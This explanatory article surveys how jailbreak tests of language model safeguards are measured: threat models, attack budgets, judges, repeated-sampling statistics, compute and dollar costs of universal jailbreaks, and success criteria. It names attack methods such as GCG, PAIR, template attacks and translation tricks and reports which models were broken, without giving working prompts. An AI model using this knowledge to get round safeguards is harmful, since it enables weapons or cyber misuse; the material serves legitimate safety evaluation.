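# Threat models and success criteria in tests of language model safeguards

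## What is measured when a model's safeguards are tested?

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, try to stop them from helping with certain tasks, such as building weapons or breaking into computer networks. A safeguard is any mechanism meant to do this. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training that makes it refuse. Others are outside it, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and limits on who may have an account. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give the prohibited help anyway.

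Developers and outside researchers test safeguards by deliberately attacking them, a practice called red teaming. They usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of prohibited requests on which the attack worked. This rate depends on the model, but just as much on who attacked it, how long they could keep trying, and what the testers counted as a success.

### The attacker

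Security researchers use a threat model to state their assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access to it, and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, a developer who says only that a model "resists jailbreaks" has not said what evidence would count against the claim.

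People who attack the same chatbot can have different goals and positions. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, to turn it against its user. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the subject, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Official terminology does not fully separate the two either. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "indirect prompt injection" only for the third-party case, but also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user is the attacker. The two attacks also exploit different weaknesses. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to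 the fact that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. A model could be good at telling its user's instructions from a stranger's and still give the user forbidden help, so a score on one problem is poor evidence about the other.

It also matters whether the attacker reaches the model through a provider or has its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A provider can put filters around a hosted model, monitor accounts and patch a weakness once someone reports it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without those filters and train it further until it stops refusing. NIST calls this power "model control" and notes that some providers give customers some of it by letting them fine-tune hosted models.

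### Image classifiers and the fixed distance

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. In the early 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a good classifier give the wrong label. To study the problem, they restricted the attacker to small changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, which means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

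With a limit of that kind, robustness has an exact definition. Take *n* test images, where image $x_i$ has the true label $y_i$, and let *f* be the classifier. Robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\text{RA}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's alteration, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change it makes to any colour value, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. An image adds to the score only if no permitted alteration can fool the classifier. Defenders could also use this definition to design classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) first specifies the attacks precisely and then trains the classifier against the worst of them.

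Nobody can check every possible alteration to an image, so testers run strong attacks and count the images the model still labels correctly. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made these bounds comparable by running the same four attacks, with no settings to tune, on every model submitted to a public leaderboard. The images and the limit on alterations were also the same for every model, and there is little room for disagreement about whether a label is wrong. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, could therefore compare 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.4% at an alteration limit of 8/255. The most robust model reached 75.28%, compared with 93.6% on unaltered images.

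Making results comparable restricted what could be tested. Real attackers are not limited to eight steps of brightness, and Carlini and colleagues call the distance-limited threat model "highly limited". They defend it as a necessary hurdle because a classifier that fails against small alterations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Croce and colleagues also excluded some kinds of classifier from the leaderboard because standard attacks could not test them reliably. These included classifiers with any randomness in their output, for which robust accuracy would need another definition. Language models, as ordinarily used, also have this randomness because they sample their answers.

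### The score for language models

The corresponding quantity for a language model *M* and a list of prohibited requests $q_1,\dots,q_n$ is

$$\text{ASR}(A,B,J)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } x\in X_{A,B}(q_i)\ \text{ gives }\ J(q_i,M(x))=1\big]$$

In words, it is the share of prohibited requests for which an attacker of class *A*, within budget *B*, finds an input that draws a response the judge *J* counts as a success. $X_{A,B}(q_i)$ is the set of inputs the attacker tries for request $q_i$ before the budget runs out. $M(x)$ is the model's response to input *x*, and the judge returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge compares the response with the original request because the attacker may have disguised the request so heavily that the input no longer resembles it.

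The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it suggests a fraction of attacks, but most studies report the fraction of *goals* that an attacker reached in at least one of several attempts. Some studies count single attempts instead, and the two rates can differ widely.

**The attacker class, *A*.** There are three main levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, and so can see every internal calculation and compute which changes to an input push the model towards complying. A black-box attacker sees only what the system returns. Some systems return scores with the text, typically the log probability that the model assigned to each word fragment, and an attacker can use these to tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before. Other systems return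 only text, which makes it hard to tell which of two refused attempts came closer.

According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing became the norm for image classifiers because it permits the strongest attacks and because researchers published their models. A defence that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand attackers with less access, but an ordinary user may be unable to reproduce a successful white-box attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for jailbreak tests, includes a check for attacks made of internal codes that no typed text can produce. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidate attacks that had passed earlier tools' checks were of this kind.

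Two attackers with the same access can still differ in how they respond to a defence. A static attack stays the same whatever system it is used against, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of a neighbouring field, states that testing a fixed defence against a fixed attack cannot support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defence or can keep trying. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive testing as the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, and much of the record of broken defences supports their view.

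Adaptive attackers are traditionally assumed to know how the defence works, because designs leak and people guess them. This assumption is known as Kerckhoffs's principle and dates from 1883. It does not require that every attacker have the model's weights. A black-box attacker may know that a safety classifier screens outputs, and how its developers trained it, while seeing only text. The defender can also keep some secrets. Carlini and colleagues allow a secret if the defender can replace it easily after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. A provider's model weights mostly meet the second, since outsiders generally cannot extract them, but not the first, since no developer can replace them quickly.

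Jailbreak studies differ in what they include in *A*. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own benchmark, includes white-box attackers but excludes any who retrain the model or write the opening of its answer. Other studies allow both. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) shows that success also varies substantially with an attack's settings, so the attack's name alone doesn't specify what was tested. Most papers try only a few of these settings.

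**The budget, *B*.** In image research, the distance limit constrained every attacker equally. *AdversariaLLM* finds no natural equivalent for language models, because realistic attackers may type nearly anything, so researchers instead limit effort, measured in queries, elapsed time or computation. An attack that takes little effort by one measure can take a lot by another. The toolbox also counts the effort of finding a jailbreak separately from the effort of asking repeatedly until it works. Budgets matter a great deal because a request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will probably succeed for someone who tries a few hundred times.

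The judge, *J*, may be a person, a list of refusal phrases that a program looks for, a trained classifier, or another language model with written instructions. These judges apply different success criteria and make different mistakes. A phrase list accepts anything that is not a recognisable refusal, including nonsense, while a strict grader accepts only a specific and convincing answer.

Testers also choose which requests to include, though this choice seldom has a symbol in formal notation. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that one large evaluation treated as prohibited. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on such a list is therefore weak evidence of danger.

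A measured ASR also depends on the attack used. The formula refers to what an attacker of class *A* can find, but the tester has run only one or a few attacks. If the judge makes no errors, the measured ASR is a lower bound on the true rate, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Why nobody has fixed the three values

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in three parts that the lack of agreed values has deeper causes than untidy habits. Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, are veterans of the image work.

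Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. "Harmful" has no formal definition, while a wrong label does. They also have no counterpart to the limit on how far an attacker may change an image. The correct label depends on the image, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is correct. Researchers therefore needed a limit that kept the picture essentially the same. A jailbreak is meant to produce output that should never appear, whatever the input, so the input doesn't need to stay close to an original. Any input is therefore allowed, including uninteresting tricks such as asking the model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied.

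The problems are also harder to solve. An attacker on images can follow a gradient towards a better attack, but text is discrete and the space of inputs is practically endless. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work in which people found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. Defenders therefore cannot generate the worst attacks automatically and train against them. This part of the argument looks the most likely to become outdated, since it depends on how good automated attackers are.

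Evaluation is also harder. Testers now use another language model to judge whether outputs are harmful, and a defence that used the same model as its filter would get a perfect score because it would block everything the judge counts as harmful. Providers also update hosted models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

Rando and colleagues report two replies to their view. Some researchers think real security problems are this messy, and that pixel limits were always a toy problem. Others hold that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler, since a defence has to prevent one kind of behaviour everywhere, whereas a classifier must get every label right. Researchers who give the first reply have a strong argument, but they concede that progress is harder to measure. In a decade of work on image classifiers, exact definitions made progress visible but did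 not solve even the toy problem. Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state its purpose. A demonstration that a deployed system can cause clear harm is worth having even if nobody can quantify the harm, while work that aims at scientific understanding should pick a narrow problem with formal rules.

### One model, several scores

An invented example shows how much these choices can affect the result. Suppose a tester puts the same 100 prohibited requests to the same model in every test. In the first test, the attacker sees only the model's text and may collect up to ten responses per request, and the judge accepts only specific, usable answers. The attacker succeeds on 8 requests. The tester then runs three more tests, each differing from the first in one condition.

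| What changes | Attacker class *A* | Budget *B* (responses per request) | Judge *J* accepts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Text only | 10 | Specific, usable answers | 8% |
| *A* | Holds the weights | 10 | Specific, usable answers | 61% |
| *B* | Text only | 1,000 | Specific, usable answers | 35% |
| *J* | Text only | 10 | Anything except a refusal | 27% |

*All figures are invented.*

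The 27% comes from the same responses as the starting test, so the tester need not query the model again. The extra 19 successes are rambling or empty answers that contain no refusal. The 61% raises a different problem. Both attackers collected ten responses per request, but the one with the weights may have used hours of computation to prepare each input, so their budgets would not have been equal if measured in money. A developer could truthfully publish 8% and a critic 61%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this sort of contrast to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

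Sampling more responses per request can greatly raise the measured attack success rate (ASR). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 prohibited requests, unaltered and without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small model with downloadable weights that Meta released in 2023. With one response per request, the ASR was 0%, whether the judge was a list of refusal phrases or a language model with a strict grading scheme. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, it was 100% by the phrase list and 50% by the strict grader. Some of those responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

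## How much effort should the attacker be allowed?

Basic probability can explain why the attack success rate rose so sharply when Nguyen and colleagues collected more responses per request. If each response has a small chance of being harmful, an attacker who collects a hundred has a good chance of getting at least one harmful response.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose one attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent, so a failure does not change the odds of the next one. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and *k* attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

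$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. A request with a 0.7% chance of success per attempt will nearly always look safe in a test that takes one response, but it is slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

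An ASR averages over many requests, and they rarely share one value of *p*. If request *i* has probability $p_i$, the expected rate after *k* attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Two models with the same average $p_i$ can have very different ASRs when the attacker is allowed more attempts. Suppose 1% of requests to one model always succeed and the other 99% never do. Its ASR is 1% whether the attacker tries each request once or a million times, because repeating a request never changes the outcome.

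| Where the weakness lies | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One request in 10 succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Calculated from the formula above.*

For a given average success rate, an even spread gives the highest rate after repeated attempts. A tester who has only a single-attempt ASR can't tell which row applies, so can't work out how often a persistent attacker would succeed. The independence assumption can also fail. An attacker who learns from refusals raises *p* with successive attempts, and a provider who suspends suspicious accounts reduces *k*.

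Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team had reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2-13B from varying the model's sampling settings, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to optimise a string added to the request. However, GCG got one scored response per request, after 500 steps of optimisation. The sampling method got 392, eight at each of 49 settings, and counted a success if the best of them passed. At *p* = 1%, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova's team suggests that a fairer comparison would also score GCG on the best of 392 strings from its 500 steps.

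They then ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each setting. The single-response ASR stayed near 20% at all settings except the most random, but the rate of at least one success in 49 rose as the output became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. This hardly changed the average but spread the chance of success more evenly across requests, as in the top row of the table.

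Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request but trying the unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and obtained an attack success rate (ASR) of 83%. The best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge, and most of the others scored below 60%. Much of the methods' measured success against this model may therefore have come from the extra attempts. ASRs are comparable only if both sides had the same budget and the same rule for counting successes, and a new jailbreak should have to outperform repeated use of the unaltered request.

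### Five units of effort

Giving both sides the same number of attempts makes a comparison fair only if the attempts take about the same effort. An attempt may be a sentence somebody typed or the result of hours of computation on a graphics processor. Researchers measure effort in at least five units, each suited to a different attacker.

| Unit | What it counts | Attacker it describes best | What it leaves out |
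|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Responses that go to the judge | A casual user who rephrases or asks again | Work done to prepare each attempt |
| Queries | Every call to the system, including those made while searching | An outsider who automates attacks through an account and risks losing it | Computation on the attacker's own machines |
| Computation | Arithmetic done by all the models involved | Someone with hardware and a downloaded model | Skill and labour |
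| Money | Usually the provider's fees or the rent of hardware | A criminal who can shop around for the cheapest target | The risk of being caught, and often wages |
| Expert hours | Skilled people's time | An organised group with specialists | Tools built beforehand |

A test should measure the attacker's effort in whichever resource the attacker would run out of first. If a provider closes accounts after 20 blocked requests, queries are scarce and computation hardly matters. If the attacker has downloaded the weights, nobody limits their queries, so the test should measure another resource, such as computation.

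### Limits on computation and on strange text

Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tried to put different attacks on an equal footing with two limits. One was a cap on total computation, at $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary sums and products that a model's calculations consist of. The other was a cap on how unnatural the attacker's text could be, measured by its perplexity. For a text of *m* word fragments $w_1,\dots,w_m$, perplexity is

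$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_{i-N+1},\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/m}$$

where *P* is the probability of a fragment given the *N* − 1 fragments before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each fragment is fairly predictable, and a string of random symbols has high perplexity. Earlier filters took these probabilities from a language model. Boreiko and colleagues took them from counts of short sequences, called N-grams, in a very large collection of text. Their objection to the older method was that its scores are not comparable between models and are hard to interpret. With counts, a tester can see exactly which sequence made a prompt look odd.

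Like the distance limit in image research, the cap on perplexity applies equally to every attacker. It also imitates a real defence, since some systems filter out high-perplexity inputs. When the team adapted popular attacks to both limits, the attack success rates against the safety-trained models of the time were lower than in the original papers. Attacks that optimise the text piece by piece still did better than attacks in which another language model writes the prompt, although a perplexity cap might seem to favour the second kind. The successful prompts relied on rare sequences, some of them typical of computer code. These results describe attacks and models from 2024, and are now mostly useful as an example of how to specify an attacker's budget.

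One objection to capping the perplexity of attack prompts is that real attackers have no reason to write natural text. Several common jailbreaks encode the request so that it looks like gibberish, and a cap would exclude some of them from the test even though they still work on the deployed system. The cap describes real attackers only if the provider enforces it with a filter, which can also block harmless users who paste in code, tables or unusual languages. If the provider does run such a filter, the tester can include it in the system under test and let the attacker write anything. The test can then measure whether the filter lowers the ASR and whether it increases over-refusal.

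In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) put no limit on the text and measured effort by computation. They borrow the work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. They argue that a defender need only make attacks take more effort than they are worth. In their example, one model complies at once and another on the tenth attempt, but after ten attempts both have an ASR of 100%. Some researchers would not cap computation, so that a defence cannot pass merely because the attack ran out of time.

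Running a model with *N* parameters over *L* tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, and the gradient calculation in a white-box attack adds roughly twice that. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computation used by the target model, by any model that helps the attacker write prompts, and by the judge. They plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used so far. Their main summary figure is the computation at which that share reaches half.

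One study tested ten models with downloadable weights, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It allowed each attack up to ten steps per request and repeated every test with ten random seeds. One attack, JailBroken, applies ready-made templates. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, using only the target's text. GCG needs the weights and tries 128 candidate changes at every step. On a Tulu 3 model without safety training, all three attacks reached a 100% success rate, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to succeed on half the requests.

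| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

*Trillions of FLOPs needed to break half the HarmBench requests within ten steps, from Ehghaghi and colleagues.*

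Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smaller one, but with templates it took less than three times as much, and an attacker can choose the templates. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from the model's size. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times the computation however well the model resists. Some of the increase does reflect better resistance, since GCG's ASR after ten steps was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one.

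The extra safety training on Qwen3 increased the computation needed for the two text-only attacks. It also made the model easier to break with GCG, which the team attributes to training on natural-language attacks alone. The gains varied by type of harm. Template attacks needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half the harassment requests as on half the cybercrime requests. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, an attacker got more successes per unit of computation than from the model without the extra training. The team suspects the cause is the training data, which has more than three times as many examples of some kinds of harm as of others. The average computation needed for an attack can therefore rise while the category a particular attacker wants remains easy to attack with little computation.

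These comparisons are better evidence of relative effort than of deterrence. A GCG run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request, which is too little to deter anyone. The team also left out attacks adapted to a particular defence and did not test the large hosted models that most people use.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Outsiders usually can't count a hosted model's FLOPs because they don't know how many parameters it has, but they can add up what an attack costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined there as one fixed method that works on at least 75% of the prohibited requests in a domain. An attacker pays this cost once and can then reuse the method, whereas *Risk Under Pressure*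 measures the computation used for each request.

Their main comparison covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, as they stood in mid-2026. It uses 360 requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests, reviewed by outside specialists, that are harmful whatever the stated purpose. The other half openly state a harmful aim. The team first sent each model every request ten times, unaltered. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Simply repeating requests, which was very effective against Llama 2, achieved little here, at least with ten tries.

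The attacks combine techniques from a set of 67, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All 1,500 are static, though some include a scripted follow-up message. The team left adaptive attacks for later editions because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat for so many combinations and requests.

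Even static attacks would have required more than two million queries if the team had run every one on every request and model. They used three stages instead, judging each attack separately for each model and domain:

1. The attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in the domain.
2. Survivors had to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests and counted as universal if they worked on at least 54.

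| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Estimated cost of the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

*From Timm and colleagues. The ranges for Grok and Gemini omit biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak and the estimate is also over $14,200.*

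Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to any of the models. Success rates for random and expert-built attacks were correlated across models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points as the random attacks, but more efficiently.

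The two cost columns answer different questions. The average is the total bill divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, and ten slight variations on a trick are less use than ten different tricks. Appendix B therefore imagines an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, discards those that work on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 103. That larger sample is big enough to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable reliability. The attacker stops at the first candidate to pass. The expected cost is

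$$\text{cost}=\bar c\times\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\times R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a query. The average chance that a candidate passes the first screen is $\bar s$, so the bracket is the expected number of queries per candidate. *V* is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate *v* passes both tests. The fraction is therefore the number of candidates the attacker can expect to test. *R* is at least 1 and grows as the successful candidates become more alike.

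The choice of measure can change which of a model's domains looks cheapest to attack. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at an average of $24. But in the Appendix B estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok, at $206. The correction for near-duplicates may explain the reversal. The cost also depends on how thrifty the attacker is. Someone who skips the first screen and gives every candidate the full test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

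These sums cover only the provider's fees and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are not what a criminal starting from scratch would pay. Since the estimate is proportional to the price of a query, a provider that halved its prices would halve its measured robustness without changing its safeguards. The announcement sensibly describes the dollar figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find.

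The judge also affects the counts. A response counted as a success only if all three automated scores from GPT-5.4-mini showed that it was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. After they re-examined the disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, the judge matched their labels 89% of the time. It counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

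A judge that misses so many successes makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If those error rates hold for strong attacks, a jailbreak with a true success rate $\alpha$ will on average score

$$0.764\,\alpha+0.023\,(1-\alpha)$$

A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would average only about 67%. The judge's errors may therefore partly explain why no universal biology jailbreaks were found. They can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure found ten against the older Grok 4.3. All four providers also blocked at least 80% of the unaltered biology requests before the model could answer.

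FAR.AI turned the attack pool into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably extract working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard deliberately allows the attacker little effort. A model that can be broken with low-effort, public techniques lacks defences its competitors already use, so failure is informative. Passing gives a developer much less information, as Timm and colleagues themselves stress.

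### No successes in 1,000 tries

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, random search produced 1,000 failures and no universal jailbreak. Suppose a fraction *p* of all the combinations in the pool would have passed. The chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%$$

If the true fraction were above 0.3%, a result of zero would have had less than a 5% chance. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 95% confidence at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes. A pool of 100 million combinations could therefore still contain about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The test does show that blind search is an inefficient way to find them.

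The $14,200 figure comes from the same rule. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. Strictly, it is a lower limit on the expected cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of the pool worked, one attacker in ten would draw a working combination within the first 35 tries.

The calculation also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way from the same pool. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks or the 500 expert-built attacks, since nobody drew the expert-built ones at random and a different expert might have built better ones. The team also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found no universal jailbreak in either, though other testers had more success with both.

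Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert red-teamers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards before FAR.AI's test, so both results could have been correct at the time. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, including some against Opus 4.8. These were successes on individual requests, a much lower bar than 75% of a domain, but they show that a model can withstand a large pool of static attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

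### Hours of expert time

AISI measures effort by the time its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models with the strongest safeguards now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request. For biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI's red team, which Davies leads, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

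The 40-fold rise is easy to overstate because it concerns biology. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents it as an improvement between model generations without mentioning this. Davies reported that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. As with the computation figures in *Risk Under Pressure*, the effort required depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies also found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credited the gains to engineering effort on safeguards.

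The latest public figure appears to be from May 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The seven-hour figure came from a different domain and a different model, so the two figures don't show a decline.

An expert hour is also hard to standardise. In another test, on a system the newspaper did not name, the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, so a few hours of human time can include many queries. Privileged access can shorten the work too. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the others one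 at a time. An outsider without this access would probably need longer. Hours from a public contest are not equivalent to hours in these tests. Anthropic claimed, according to HEAL Security, that over 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Whether seven hours is a strong defence depends on the attacker. It would hardly delay a group prepared to spend months on a biological weapon, provided the group had someone skilled enough to find a jailbreak. A lone attacker without that skill might never succeed, or might lose the account first. If a specialist publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the provider blocks it.

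## When does an answer count as a successful jailbreak?

How many attempts, dollars or hours an attacker needs depends on what the tester counts as a success. Researchers use five main criteria, listed here from most lenient to strictest.

| Criterion | A response succeeds if | What the criterion may wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | It contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" | Nonsense, and refusals in other words |
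| A judge model's yes or no | A model labels it as harmful help | Vague or useless answers on a harmful subject |
| Graded score | Its score for specific, convincing content passes a threshold | Detailed answers that are wrong |
| Rubric | It contains enough of the details a full answer needs | Answers with the right details and a fatal error elsewhere |
| Expert review | A specialist decides that it would help | Very little, but specialists are slow and expensive |

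Phrase lists were common in early jailbreak research. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that only commercial chat models were used more often as judges. Running a list takes very little computation, and later teams often reused the list from a well-known attack to get comparable numbers. The lists had obvious gaps. The one published with GCG, for example, did not include "not legal" or "not ethical". Ran's team tested nine lists on 50 jailbreak attempts that people had already labelled, 31 of them as successful. The best lists agreed with the labels 64% of the time, compared with 62% for simply calling every attempt a success.

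*HarmBench* (2024) gave researchers a shared definition of success by combining a fixed set of requests with a classifier trained to decide whether a response was actually harmful. Its first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), the classifier approximates human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does. But because its verdict is only yes or no, a thin outline counts the same as full instructions.

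Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made usefulness to the attacker the criterion. They suspected that published success rates were exaggerated. One paper had reported 43% against GPT-4 merely from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and when Souly's team tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. Their judge decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

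$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

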